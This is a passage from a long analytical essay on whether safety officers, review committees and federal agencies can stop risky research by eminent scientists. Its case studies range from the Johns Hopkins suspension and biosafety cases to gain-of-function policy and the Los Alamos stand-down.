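If reporting a violation might cost the university tens of millions of dollars, however, its managers have a motive to describe the violation as minor or to settle it without a record. Regulators may also hesitate to punish hundreds of innocent scientists for the conduct of one. The threat works only if the vice-president in the example believes the regulator might carry it out. If she thought the chance of losing the $200 million was one in a thousand, she would go back to supporting her star.

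### Johns Hopkins, 2001

In 2001 Johns Hopkins University was receiving about $300 million a year from the NIH, more than any other university. On 4 May Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old technician at its asthma centre, inhaled the chemical hexamethonium as a volunteer in a study of how airways stay open. She developed a cough, her lungs failed, and she died on 2 June.

Doctors had once used hexamethonium to treat high blood pressure, but the Food and Drug Administration had not approved it for inhalation. Papers from the 1950s linked it to lung damage. Neither Alkis Togias, who led the study, nor the IRB that approved it had found these papers. An earlier volunteer had developed a cough after inhaling the chemical, and Togias had not reported the cough to the IRB before Roche took her dose.

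On 19 July the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) suspended the assurance that covered the medical school and its hospitals. An assurance is an institution's written promise to follow the human-subjects rules, and without one it cannot carry out federally funded research on people. The order halted more than 2,000 studies, except for participants whose health depended on continuing. OHRP faulted both the experiment and the board, which had never discussed most new proposals individually at a full meeting.

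Hopkins protested that the suspension was unwarranted, but it also sent OHRP a corrective plan. The general halt lasted less than a week. Studies then resumed in stages, many only after a new review. The university added review boards and settled with Roche's family. Togias later took a senior post at NIH's institute for allergy and infectious diseases.

The Hopkins board already had every legal power that an IRB has. It could have refused the study, or suspended it after the first volunteer's cough if anyone had reported the cough to the board. The board needed information to use these powers effectively, and because it seldom discussed proposals one by one, it was poorly placed to get it. An outside office stopped the work after a death, so the case cannot show that an internal officer would have prevailed over an eminent scientist.

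The Hopkins suspension shows that federal officials would halt research across a whole institution, even the one with the most to lose. They had already suspended human research at Duke University for several days in 1999. After 2001, a research dean who wanted to rush a study past a reluctant board had to consider that one experiment could shut down a thousand others. The shutdown mostly harmed researchers who had done nothing wrong, which gave them an interest in a properly staffed board.

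### NIH proposes an assurance for biosafety

Biosafety committees have had no close equivalent of the Hopkins assurance. Institutions currently register these committees with NIH and update the details each year. In March 2026 ABSA International asked NIH to give biosafety oversight clear authority, standards and funding, comparable to those of the committees for human and animal research. It also wanted NIH to define the role of the institutional official, the executive who would presumably handle a committee's disputes.

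NIH began revising its biosafety rules in September 2025 (NIH, 2025) and published a draft in August 2026. The draft would replace registration with a written assurance, valid for up to four years, which NIH would have to approve and could later restrict or withdraw. No covered research could take place without one. Each institution would also have to set out its lines of authority for biosafety and, as far as possible, link to public documents describing what its committee may do. A university with vague rules on who can stop work would therefore have to show NIH that they are vague.

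The draft would also cover more hazards, adding toxins, prions and natural pathogens that cause human disease. The current guidelines concern engineered genetic material, so even a dangerous virus can fall outside them if it is unmodified, unless the university has asked its committee to review such work too. NIH proposes to leave genetically modified plants out of the new version.

Under the NIH draft, a committee's approval would expire after three years at most, and the PI would then have to apply again. This would give committees more power over long-running programmes, because a committee with no express right to suspend an experiment could at least decline to renew its approval. But three years is a long time to wait if the problem is serious, and the draft still doesn't give the committee or the biosafety officer an express power to stop work before then. The existing guidelines apply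 until NIH issues a final version, and institutions would then have six months before the new policy took effect.

NIH itself can also stop a whole category of research. In September 2026, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed as paused all projects flagged as potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful. A government-wide policy issued that July will replace the pause with prohibitions and outside review, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. UCLA (2026) told its researchers that institutions have 180 days from the policy's issue, or until late January 2027, to set up their own procedures. To enforce such a pause, a biosafety officer only has to show that the project is on the list.

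### Do committees of colleagues ever refuse?

These committees' legal powers have little effect if members never use them, and they have reasons not to. Most members are employees of the institution, many are scientists who will need their own proposals approved, and the chief executive appoints the animal committee. The professors Huising and Silbey studied did not want to be bothered with one another's violations, and such people would not judge a famous colleague harshly.

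A low refusal rate is weak evidence of this, because the rules discourage committees from refusing. An animal committee can approve a proposal, demand changes or withhold approval. If it withholds approval, it must give reasons and hear the scientist's reply, and it may then reconsider. A proposal that a committee sent back three times and made much safer is still recorded as an approval.

Suspensions are also hard to count, because a scientist can agree to stop before the committee votes. A committee's suspension of an animal study must be reported to the Department of Agriculture. If the scientist stops voluntarily, there is no suspension to report, and official figures will show no action by the committee, though NIH may still need to be told about the underlying violation. An officer can persuade the scientist to stop by pointing out that this avoids a report to the department. If he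 agrees, the work stops sooner than it would if she waited for a committee meeting.

An experiment published in *Science* in 2001 gives better evidence about how committees judge. The psychologists Scott Plous and Harold Herzog had animal committees at 50 American universities supply three recent proposals each, and gave every proposal to a second committee at another university. The two committees agreed about approval no more often than chance would predict. This suggests that committees don't approve everything everywhere, since they would then have agreed nearly all the time. But a star scientist whose proposal is rejected could also reasonably argue on appeal that another university's committee might have approved it.

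Since June 2025, NIH has required institutions to post the minutes of institutional biosafety committee meetings on a public website. Outsiders can now begin to check how often a committee demanded changes or postponed a decision, and whether it treated well-funded laboratories differently from the rest.

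## Who has stopped research on dangerous pathogens?

In *The Making of a Biosafety Officer*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, an officer with 28 years in the job recalls a class on the politics of university safety. Students learned that the person who could shut a laboratory in theory might be unable to do it in practice, and that tenured professors often got more leniency than other staff. The class also discussed how to use the biosafety committee so that a decision didn't seem to come from one person.

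In most of the published cases, someone other than an officer stopped the work, usually a federal agency or the head of a laboratory.

### Gene-splicing from 1971 to 1980

Scientists themselves made one of the earliest stops in genetic engineering. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biologist Paul Berg, told a summer course about their plan to join DNA from a monkey virus to DNA from a bacterial virus and put the result into bacteria. Robert Pollack, one of the instructors, phoned Berg to talk him out of it, and Berg dropped the experiment. Three years later Berg chaired a committee of eminent biologists that asked colleagues to pause certain kinds of gene-splicing until someone had assessed the hazards. No violation of that voluntary pause has come to light.

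NIH replaced the pause with guidelines. A race among several laboratories to clone the insulin gene soon put those guidelines under strain. At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), postdoctoral researcher Axel Ullrich used a new plasmid, a ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria. NIH's advisory committee had provisionally approved the plasmid in January 1977, but the guidelines also required NIH's director to certify it. Ullrich heard of the approval third-hand by phone and apparently took it as permission.

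He learned of the mistake at a laboratory meeting on 4 February, but the work continued. On 1 March an NIH official told the laboratory's director, Howard Goodman, that nobody had certified the plasmid. The next day Ullrich confirmed that he had cloned the gene, the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned. The team argued about what to do, and a senior UCSF professor telephoned NIH's deputy director. On 19 March Ullrich destroyed the bacteria.

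The scientists stopped the work themselves because of what NIH told them, and the university's own review committee did not hear about it for months. The team lost little, because NIH certified a different plasmid in April, and the group cloned the gene again and published in June. The plasmid they had given up proved to be the safer one, and NIH certified it in July. After a reporter for *Science* revealed the episode in September, the Senate held a hearing, but neither UCSF nor NIH took further action against anyone.

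NIH was stricter with Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School, who had sat on the committee that wrote the guidelines and had publicly called the dangers imaginary. Hays reports in *NIH Restores Funding to Former Harvard Scientist* that a graduate student said Thomas was doing experiments in a laboratory with too little containment. When the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, then requested his records, NIH turned out to have no signed safety agreement on file for his work. NIH froze the use of his $112,000 grant for gene-splicing but let him continue his other research.

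The freeze lasted about five months. By the time NIH lifted it in June 1978, Thomas had moved his laboratory to California. Investigators at Harvard and NIH found that he had broken no safety rule, and NIH blamed the missing agreement on Harvard, Thomas and itself. But he had told Harvard's biosafety committee that NIH was withholding his grants until the committee approved his laboratory, and he later admitted that he "misspoke". A committee under that kind of pressure can call the funder to check whether the claim is true.

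UCLA's institutional review board refused to approve an experiment by a department chair, Martin Cline, but he had already tried it abroad. Cline, a blood specialist, wanted to treat patients with inherited blood disorders by inserting genes into their bone marrow cells. The board spent 14 months on his proposal. He resisted an outside review because he wanted to keep his ideas from competitors, and the board let him reject direct rivals as reviewers. All four experts it then consulted called the experiment premature. In July 1980, days before the board formally refused, Cline treated one patient in Israel and another in Italy. He used recombinant DNA after promising the Israeli hospital and both patients that he would not.

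Scientists at NIH heard rumours and asked questions, and the *Los Angeles Times* published the story that October. Cline resigned as chair and lost several grants. For three years he had to attach the investigators' report to certain applications, including any for NIH money. The board had prevented the work in Los Angeles, but it could not stop a scientist from working with collaborators overseas.

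The case of Ian Kennedy at the University of California, San Diego, is weaker evidence than it looks. Kennedy acknowledged in August 1980 that he had accidentally cloned the wrong virus, in breach of the guidelines. The Michigan Daily's *Scientist responsible for faulty cloning suspended* (1980), an Associated Press story, describes a one-day suspension after someone stole a bottle of rabies vaccine virus from the laboratory he shared, although the headline suggests that he was suspended for the cloning. The university changed the locks, posted guards and let him return once the laboratory was secure. Kennedy said that an anonymous caller had phoned his home six to eight times in recent months to say that his work was dangerous and must stop. Science News' *Gene-Splicer Quits UCSD* (1980) reported that he left the university that autumn.

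### Wisconsin locks out Gary Splitter

The University of Wisconsin–Madison barred Gary Splitter from laboratory research after he had been on its faculty for nearly 32 years. He studied *Brucella*, a select agent that causes a long, flu-like illness in people. The American Veterinary Medical Association's *Wisconsin professor suspended for unauthorized research* (2010) traces the case to August 2007, when inspectors from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) made a routine visit and found that his laboratory had made antibiotic-resistant strains without approval from the university or the government. An infection with such a strain could be harder to treat.

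The university closed the laboratory and had the bacteria destroyed. According to AVMA, the laboratory closed in or before January 2008, but the university restricted Splitter's access in December 2008. In January 2010 the provost revoked his laboratory privileges for five years, backdated to December 2008. Splitter could still teach, analyse data and write papers. The university also paid a $40,000 fine.

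Splitter said he had known about one of the strains but believed it needed no special approval, because doctors don't treat the disease with the antibiotic concerned. He faulted the biosafety committee for not asking for details of every piece of engineered DNA. The provost replied that his explanation "lacked credibility". Splitter was well placed to know what the committee asked for. He had served on it from August 2003 to February 2006, and federal regulators contended his laboratory's violations began in that period, according to UW-Madison's *Suspended UW researcher served on biosafety panel*.

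Investigators also criticized the university. According to UW-Madison's *Reports find UW lab oversight weak*, at least two of his staff had caught brucellosis in separate incidents, and one had cysts in the brain. Neither had caught one of the resistant strains. The infections should have drawn attention to the laboratory, but only a federal inspection uncovered the unapproved work.

Once the inspectors had done so, the university upheld its punishment of Splitter, a tenured professor, for years. Inside Higher Ed called such a punishment extremely rare. An associate dean said that breaking the rules puts "your entire program" at risk, meaning everyone else's select-agent research as well as Splitter's. Although Splitter was an established scientist, the university valued its wider programme more than his laboratory. He decided not to appeal because of the cost.

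### Closures by federal agencies and laboratory heads

The government's power over pathogen research grew after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators in 2001. The officer writing in Issues in Science and Technology recalls that many researchers destroyed their samples and gave up the work rather than comply with the new select-agent rules. The officer also had to tell some microbiologists that their nationality now disqualified them. Both times, the officer delivered a decision the government had already made, and the scientists had nobody on campus to appeal to.

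The CDC stopped all research on select agents at Texas A&M University in 2007. A laboratory worker there had caught brucellosis in February 2006 after cleaning a chamber used to expose animals to the bacterium. University officials knew the diagnosis by April but did not report it to the CDC, as the law required. The Sunshine Project, a small campaign group in Austin, requested the university's records under the Texas open-records law, and the university then reported the infection, a year late. The CDC halted the *Brucella* work in April 2007. In June the group revealed that other workers had tested positive for exposure to the bacterium that causes Q fever, and the CDC extended the suspension to all the university's select-agent research. The suspension lasted into 2008, and the university paid a $1 million penalty.

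In July 2019 the CDC shut down similar work at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, one of the country's main centres for defence against biological weapons. A flood had damaged the plant that sterilized the institute's waste water, and the replacement system had mechanical problems. CDC inspectors also found staff failing to follow safety procedures. The agency allowed some work to restart in November and restored full permission the following March. The Army needed the research, but the law gave its commanders no way to overrule the CDC.

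The same institute had halted its own research ten years earlier. In January 2009 an inventory check found 20 vials of a dangerous virus in a box that should have held 16. The institute was already under scrutiny because the FBI had named one of its scientists, Bruce Ivins, as the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters. In February its commander ordered research to stop while staff counted everything in the freezers. They found more than 9,000 vials that were not listed in the database. Most work resumed after about four months.

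In July 2014 the CDC's director, Thomas Frieden, closed two of the agency's laboratories in Atlanta and stopped all shipments from its high-containment laboratories after scientists discovered two accidents. In June a member of the bioterrorism laboratory had seen bacteria growing on a plate that should have been sterile. The laboratory had already sent supposedly dead anthrax to colleagues who handled it with little protection, and some 80 employees may have been at risk. While investigating, Frieden learned that the CDC's influenza laboratory had sent out a mild virus contaminated with deadly H5N1 bird flu. Scientists at the Department of Agriculture had discovered the contamination in May and told the influenza laboratory, but the news took about six weeks to reach Frieden. The head of the bioterrorism laboratory resigned.

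NIH closed one of its own laboratories in April 2025. The Integrated Research Facility, also at Fort Detrick, studied Ebola and other lethal viruses. NIH put its director, the virologist Connie Schmaljohn, on leave. The health department blamed the conduct of contract staff, which it said had damaged the facility's safety culture. It gave no date for reopening and did not say publicly who first reported the problem.

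Prosecutors can stop a scientist too. KFF Health News' *American Scientists See Prosecutions as Part of Federal Campaign Against Them* describes the June 2026 arrest of Vincent Munster, a virologist at NIH's Rocky Mountain Laboratories, and a research fellow there. Prosecutors charged them with conspiring to smuggle mpox virus into the United States and lying to border agents, who had stopped them at Detroit airport in January. FBI tests confirmed that the viruses were inactivated. An arrest removes a researcher regardless of what his employer wants, and scientists who fear arrest may become less willing to report their own mistakes.

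### Yoshihiro Kawaoka's accidents

Yoshihiro Kawaoka, a virologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, is a star scientist. His group and a rival team in Rotterdam each found changes that let H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Supporters said the work would help health agencies recognize a dangerous strain in nature. Critics feared that an accident could start a pandemic. NIH funded both groups, and Wisconsin built an influenza research institute for Kawaoka's group.

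Complaints about his laboratory's safety began before the ferret experiments. Katsnelson reported in *Biosafety concerns at U of Wisconsin Ebola lab* that in 2007 the Sunshine Project accused the lab of working with Ebola genetic material under weaker containment than NIH required. The material was DNA copies that could not replicate or cause infection, so the complaint was more about compliance than danger.

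In 2013 the laboratory had two accidents with H5N1. In one, a researcher pricked a finger with a contaminated needle and then quarantined at home. The Intercept (2022) classes both accidents as low-risk exposures, after which NIH's guidelines allow home quarantine. The guidelines do not allow it when someone may have inhaled the virus. In December 2019 an air hose came loose from a trainee's breathing equipment during work with infected ferrets, raising that possibility. The university concluded that the trainee had not been exposed and did not report the accident to NIH until February 2020. NIH thought the university should have reported it immediately.

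The university's safety staff therefore knew about the accidents. NIH's rules gave them no power to halt the experiments, but because the virus was a select agent, the university's responsible official could probably have kept people out of the laboratory. There is no public record of the university ordering Kawaoka to stop his research after either year's accidents. NIH kept funding him. Jessica Tucker, an official in the NIH office that oversees biosafety, told The Intercept, "We want to be cautious about when we use that stick", referring to the threat of ending a grant.

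Wisconsin punished Splitter and spared the more famous Kawaoka, but their cases also differed in whether the work had been approved. Splitter's laboratory had made strains without approval, which inspectors could establish from the paperwork. Kawaoka's accidents happened during experiments that the university and NIH had approved. An officer who wanted to stop them would have had to challenge one of the world's leading experts on the virus and argue that approved work was too dangerous. A less eminent scientist with the same approvals might have received the same treatment, so the comparison doesn't show whether Kawaoka's fame protected him.

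Kawaoka's most contentious experiments stopped twice. In January 2012, he and other leading influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which they extended to a year while governments reviewed the research. In October 2014, after the accidents at the CDC, the White House paused federal funding for experiments that could make influenza and two other kinds of virus more dangerous. NIH halted 21 projects, including Kawaoka's, but later exempted 10 of them. The pause ended in December 2017. The health department then approved his work under a new review system, and the trainee's hose came loose after Kawaoka had restarted the experiments.

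### The executive order of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "dangerous gain-of-function research". It ended federal funding for such work in China, Iran and other countries whose oversight the government considered inadequate. Within the United States, agencies had to suspend federally funded projects of this kind until a new policy was ready. Under the order, the government may treat a researcher's violation as the employer's, withdraw current funding and bar the violator from federal life-science grants for up to five years.

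NIH issued notices on 7 May and 18 June about suspending or ending such projects, and gave institutions until the end of June to search their own grants for them. Journalists reported in July that around 40 projects had been flagged, including studies of tuberculosis. NIH's notices did not name the projects, so outsiders cannot easily check how many were dangerous or how many belonged to leading scientists. The new policy was due within 120 days but took more than 14 months, and projects NIH had paused as an interim measure were still on hold in September 2026.

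That July, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) turned the pause into a prohibition on federal funding. It states that where risks clearly outweigh benefits, the research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance". The policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. A new federal board will examine doubtful proposals and advise the agency that would fund them. The policy does not yet cover privately funded research, though officials will consider extending controls to it.

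Earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that the new policy depends instead on what an experiment might lead to. It therefore covers dangerous work on unlisted microbes, but an officer can no longer decide whether an experiment is covered by checking a list. The principal investigator, who has the most to lose from a stop, must also keep assessing whether the work falls under the policy, and so is the first to judge whether a stop is necessary.

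The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's categories are too broad and will weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps detect, prevent and treat disease. The policy exempts the development of essential medical products, but scientists and officials may disagree about which experiments qualify.

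### How many stops began with an officer?

Leaving aside the voluntary pauses, the government-wide funding pauses and Munster's arrest, ten cases remain in which someone halted or refused particular work.

| Case | What prompted the stop | Who stopped the work | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF, 1977 | A warning from an NIH official | The laboratory | Weeks |
| Harvard, 1978 | A student's report and a campaign group's records request | NIH | About five months |
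| UCLA, 1980 | Review of the proposal | The university's review board | Held at UCLA, but Cline went abroad |
| UC San Diego, 1980 | A theft | The university | One day |
| Texas A&M, 2007 | A campaign group's records request | CDC | Into 2008 |
| Wisconsin, 2008 | A CDC inspection | The university | Five years |
| Fort Detrick, 2009 | An inventory check | The institute's commander | About four months |
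| CDC, 2014 | Scientists' observations | The agency's director | Varied by laboratory |
| Fort Detrick, 2019 | A CDC inspection | CDC | Eight months, with some work resuming after four |
| Integrated Research Facility, 2025 | Staff conduct; who reported it is unclear | NIH | No end date at the time |

Federal officials or inspectors prompted three of the ten stops, and campaigners prompted two, one with a student's help. Safety or security staff prompted at most one, and only if the inventory check at Fort Detrick is counted. Journalists prompted none. They made the UCSF and UCLA cases public, but only after Ullrich had destroyed his bacteria and Cline had treated his patients.

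These figures are a poor guide to how often officers succeed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that officers across the country notice 200 serious problems and settle 180 of them privately. If inspectors and campaigners expose 8 of the other 20, the public will see eight stops by outsiders and none by officers, although officers dealt with 90% of the problems. The officer writing in Issues in Science and Technology describes a real problem that was settled privately. A researcher had left part of a plague project off the forms, and the review committee discovered it only by asking questions. Nobody fell ill, and no newspaper reported the case.

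Outside agencies have halted work for months even though powerful institutions wanted it to continue. Universities have also restrained senior professors, but in the Splitter case the university acted after a federal inspection. None of the ten cases clearly shows a biosafety officer ordering an eminent scientist to stop and winning the appeal.

Radiation safety offers a closer match. In January 1988 a small amount of radioactive sulphur from Harold Varmus's laboratory at UCSF apparently went out with the ordinary rubbish. Five days later campus officials barred the laboratory from ordering isotopes for at least two weeks, according to *Isotopes lost* (Piller, 1988), an article in the campus newspaper. Varmus could use what he already had, but he couldn't borrow more from colleagues, and he had to pass a safety exam and an inspection before he could order again. Two department chairs criticized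 the penalties. The radiation safety committee had agreed to them only after much discussion. At the time, the state was holding up renewal of the campus's permit because of 33 earlier violations. Lewis Williams, another prominent scientist under the same ban, complained that his group was suffering for having promptly reported its own lost isotopes. Varmus shared a Nobel Prize the following year and later became director of NIH.

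## Could anyone stop the scientists at Los Alamos?

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico designed the first atomic bombs and still does nuclear weapons work that no other American laboratory can do. The government owns the site and pays a contractor to run it. Since 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within the Department of Energy, has supervised the contractor. A professor's leverage often comes from grants, but scientists at Los Alamos have leverage because the military needs their work.

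### Groves overrides his security officers

In 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the programme to build the atomic bomb, wanted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer to direct the laboratory. Oppenheimer's wife and brother had both belonged to the Communist Party, and Army security officers did not trust him. Groves recalled in 1954, in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, that the officers had reported they "could not and would not clear him".

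Oppenheimer was already in the job by the summer. The Nuclear Museum (1943) reproduces a letter of 25 February that addresses him as scientific director. The officers were formally deciding whether to approve him, but refusing would have meant removing the head of a laboratory that was already running.

Groves settled the matter on 20 July by ordering that the clearance be issued without delay, "irrespective of the information which you have concerning Mr. Oppenheimer", whom he called "absolutely essential to the project". Isegoria's blog post *He had had almost no administrative experience of any kind*, which quotes Groves's own account, gives the text of the order. Groves explained that Oppenheimer's potential value outweighed any security risk, and that he wanted to end the discussion.

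Groves did not think his security officers were competent to decide. He testified that the project involved many things whose significance a security officer would not know, so he read the original interview reports himself and ignored the officers' conclusions. He knew the file as well as they did and the project far better, so they had little of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, meaning effective control over decisions.

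Groves was responsible for both secrecy and speed. The Secretary of War had ordered him to produce the bomb at the earliest possible date and to save every day he could. If Oppenheimer had turned out to be a spy, Groves would have taken the blame for that too. But everyone would have noticed a laboratory without a director, whereas a leak might have gone undiscovered for years. Even a conscientious manager in that position will tend to favour the scientist.

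Oppenheimer was not the only exception. In August 1943 the Military Policy Committee (1943), which supervised the project, discussed a system of "vouching" at Los Alamos, a procedure for overriding the security officers. It existed because many people essential to the work could not be properly cleared.

The officers lost their veto but kept watching Oppenheimer. Army agents followed him and listened to his telephone calls. Groves also worried about his safety. Nine days after the clearance order, Groves (1943), in *Oppenheimer's Travel Guidance*, asked him to stay out of aeroplanes and not to drive more than a few miles. Although the officers distrusted him, Oppenheimer was in charge of security inside the main technical area, where night patrols picked up about 30 unsecured documents a week, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*.

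Two scientists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, spied for the Soviet Union, but no good evidence has emerged that Oppenheimer did. Groves seems to have been right about him, though one good outcome is not enough to show that overriding the officers was a sound policy. Boris Pash, an Army counter-intelligence officer who had urged Oppenheimer's removal, went to Europe later in 1943 to lead a mission investigating German atomic research.

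### The clearance Oppenheimer lost

Oppenheimer left Los Alamos in 1945 and became an adviser to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the bomb programme. The Commission suspended his clearance in December 1953. On 29 June 1954 it voted four to one against restoring it, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire.

At the hearing that spring, a lawyer asked Groves whether he would clear Oppenheimer now. Groves had given the clearance in 1943 because of Oppenheimer's importance, but he replied that he would not do so now under his reading of the Atomic Energy Act, which required the Commission to determine that a person's access to secrets would not endanger national security. He thought that a 5 or 10 percent chance of danger was enough to refuse, and that the Commission could give no weight to a person's past performance or usefulness. He added, "I don't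 care how important the man is".

If Groves read the law correctly, Congress had taken away the star's main argument. But the wording of the law cannot explain the result, because the Commission had cleared Oppenheimer under the same Act in 1947, when it already had the FBI's file on his past. He was then chairman of its scientific advisory committee. By 1954 he had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb and made an enemy of the Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss. The country also had other weapons designers by then. Much of the information against him was more than ten years old, and the Commission acted on it only once the people in charge no longer wanted him.

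In December 2022 the Secretary of Energy, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the 1954 decision because the process had been unfair. Oppenheimer had died in 1967.

### Peter Nanos stops the whole laboratory

On 7 July 2004 two classified computer disks were reported missing at Los Alamos. A week later a laser partially blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing eye protection. On 16 July the laboratory's director, Peter Nanos, a retired vice admiral, ordered all work to stop except activities he designated as critical.

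The fullest account is *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Laboratory officials told the auditors that employees in both incidents had ignored procedures and then tried to cover up what had happened. Reportable safety, security and environmental incidents had also risen, from 81 in fiscal year 2002 to 98 in the year to June 2004. NNSA's local manager had discussed halting facilities one at a time, but he and the laboratory had not agreed on a plan. He supported the wider stop when Nanos proposed it.

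NNSA at first questioned whether Nanos had the authority to halt the whole laboratory. It then concluded that prudent management under the contract could include suspending operations until they were safe and secure. The contractor at the time was the University of California, which had run Los Alamos since 1943.

Stopping took a day, but restarting took up to ten months. Managers sorted the laboratory's work into 384 activities and graded each by risk:

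- They rated 341 activities low-risk, mostly office work and unclassified computing. These could resume once supervisors had met each employee individually and an associate director had approved. All had permission by 18 August.
- They rated 25 as moderately hazardous. A team had to assess its own work, a review board had to check the assessment, and both Nanos and NNSA's local manager had to sign. The last of these got permission in December.
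- They rated 18 as most hazardous, including work with nuclear materials. These also needed an independent review of the facility, and about a fifth were still waiting in February 2005.

Work with classified disks and drives also needed the approval of the Deputy Secretary of Energy. A scientist therefore could not restart a hazardous experiment by winning over one sympathetic manager. Stops at universities have often lacked this protection.

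The director was willing to halt almost everything, but did not halt the work the government most needed. Managers could exempt any activity they considered essential to the laboratory's mission, however dangerous, as long as NNSA gave it special oversight. In April 2005, with the stand-down still in force, the laboratory carried out an explosive test for the Navy's W76 warhead under such an exemption.

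### The disks that never existed

By mid-August, reporters were hearing that no disks were missing. Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004) described a possible mix-up over bar codes, which the laboratory would not confirm. GAO later reported that investigators had found inventory numbers for two disks that nobody had ever created, so no secrets were missing. They also found that the responsible employees had falsified the records to hide the mistake.

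Nanos had already insulted much of his staff. In July he warned of "cowboys" who thought the rules didn't apply to them, and said people in Washington could not understand how a group that claimed to be so intelligent could be so inept. The laboratory suspended 23 people, 19 of them over the disks. It later fired four and punished eight others, according to Physics Today's *LANL Resumes Work, Morale Stays Low* (2004). One of the four, the laser physicist David Cremers, was preparing to appeal.

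Many scientists thought Nanos had overreacted. Brad Lee Holian, a theoretical physicist who had been at Los Alamos for 32 years, used his idle time to compare safety records. He concluded that Los Alamos had performed better since 2000 than comparable Energy Department laboratories, and that one day on safety and one on security would have been enough. Holian had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. NNSA's local manager, who also had an interest in the matter, told GAO that Los Alamos was ten years behind other sites in safety practice.

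In January 2005, a computer scientist at the laboratory started a blog that became a forum for discontented employees. Members of Congress read from it at a hearing in May, but the complaints won the scientists little sympathy. SecurityInfoWatch's *Government Denies $14M Costs for Los Alamos Security Shutdown* (2005) reports that lawmakers from both parties criticized a "culture of noncompliance" and that one suggested closing Los Alamos altogether.

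Later that month Nanos left for a post at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon. The stand-down officially ended on 27 May, after he had left. The scientists had been unable to get it lifted, although Nanos had won over few of them.

The University of California also stopped being the laboratory's sole manager. In June 2006 a consortium that included the university and the engineering company Bechtel took over, according to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory*. The stand-down cannot have started this change, because the Energy Department had already decided in 2003 to let others compete for the contract.

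### What did the stand-down cost?

In February 2005 the laboratory put the cost at $119 million, while NNSA gave an upper limit of $367 million. By the end of May the figures had risen to $121 million and $370 million. The table shows GAO's breakdown of the later figures.

| Millions of dollars | Laboratory's estimate | NNSA's upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Labour on research programmes | 74 | 196 |
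| Labour on support work | 23 | Included in the share below |
| Materials, subcontractors and other costs | 24 | 20 |
| Share of the laboratory's support costs | 0 | 154 |
| Total | 121 | 370 |

Most of the gap comes from two accounting choices. GAO illustrates the first with a hypothetical unit that spends $10,000 a day on labour, with 40 percent of its time on low-risk work, 50 percent on moderate-risk work and 10 percent on high-risk work. The laboratory would count $6,000 a day as the cost of the stand-down once low-risk work resumed, and $1,000 a day once moderate-risk work resumed too. NNSA would count the full $10,000 a day until the last activity had restarted. The second choice was whether to include the cost of administration and other support. The laboratory's figure would have been about $155 million if it had included the support costs it left out.

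GAO found that neither total was accurate, because the laboratory had not recorded how people spent their time. When NNSA asked it to reconstruct the records from October 2004, the laboratory replied that this would take more than 16,000 hours and cost $1.6 million.

Most of the money was also wages the government would have paid anyway, so the real loss was the work people could not do. The design review for the refurbished W76 warhead came three months late. Sandia National Laboratories, which depended on parts from Los Alamos, could not make 300 components worth $75,000 each. Visiting researchers lost at least 135 days on the laboratory's powerful magnets. But the nuclear weapons programme had to move only one major delivery date, and almost all programmes had caught up by the end of September 2005. That assessment comes from programme managers, who had reason to say they were back on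 schedule.

But staff also found 430 safety and security problems that they had to fix before restarting, and another 3,047 that could wait. Those findings would have been useful whether or not the disks existed. Serious lapses continued, though. In March 2005 several employees took off protective equipment in a contaminated area and were exposed to airborne radioactive material. In June two people inhaled acid fumes, and one of them did not report it for seven weeks, despite going to hospital.

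### The plutonium rods

If too much plutonium sits too close together, it can start a chain reaction and release a deadly burst of radiation. Three workers at Los Alamos died this way between 1945 and 1958. Criticality safety engineers calculate how much plutonium workers can safely put in one place and advise them when something goes wrong. An engineer needs about 18 months of training to qualify and up to five years to become proficient.

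By 2011 these engineers and their allies had been warning the laboratory for years. An NNSA assessment in 2005 found that the criticality safety programme did not meet the department's requirements. In 2006 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that Congress created in 1988 to oversee weapons sites, concluded that the laboratory had ten criticality engineers and needed more than three times as many. In 2007 board members found much more plutonium in the vaults than inventories showed, and the laboratory shut its plutonium building, PF-4, for a month. It promised to meet the standards that year, then moved the date to 2008, then to 2010, then to 2011.

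On 11 August 2011 a technician put eight plutonium rods side by side for a photograph. He had no permission to use the sealed workstation he put them in, and he exceeded its limit by about 25 percent. The Center for Public Integrity's *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* (2017), by a team of investigative journalists, reports that a supervisor came back from lunch, saw the danger and had the technician move the rods apart. The rules instead required everyone to leave the room, because hands and bodies reflect neutrons back towards the metal and can set off a chain reaction. A more senior official let other work in the room continue.

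Doug Bowen, the laboratory's leading criticality engineer, did not learn of it until about 90 minutes after the discovery. He told the journalists senior managers had delayed calling in experts because they feared publicity. He also said an executive from one of the contractors had told him "all the time" that the laboratory did not need a criticality safety programme. The executive did not respond to requests for comment.

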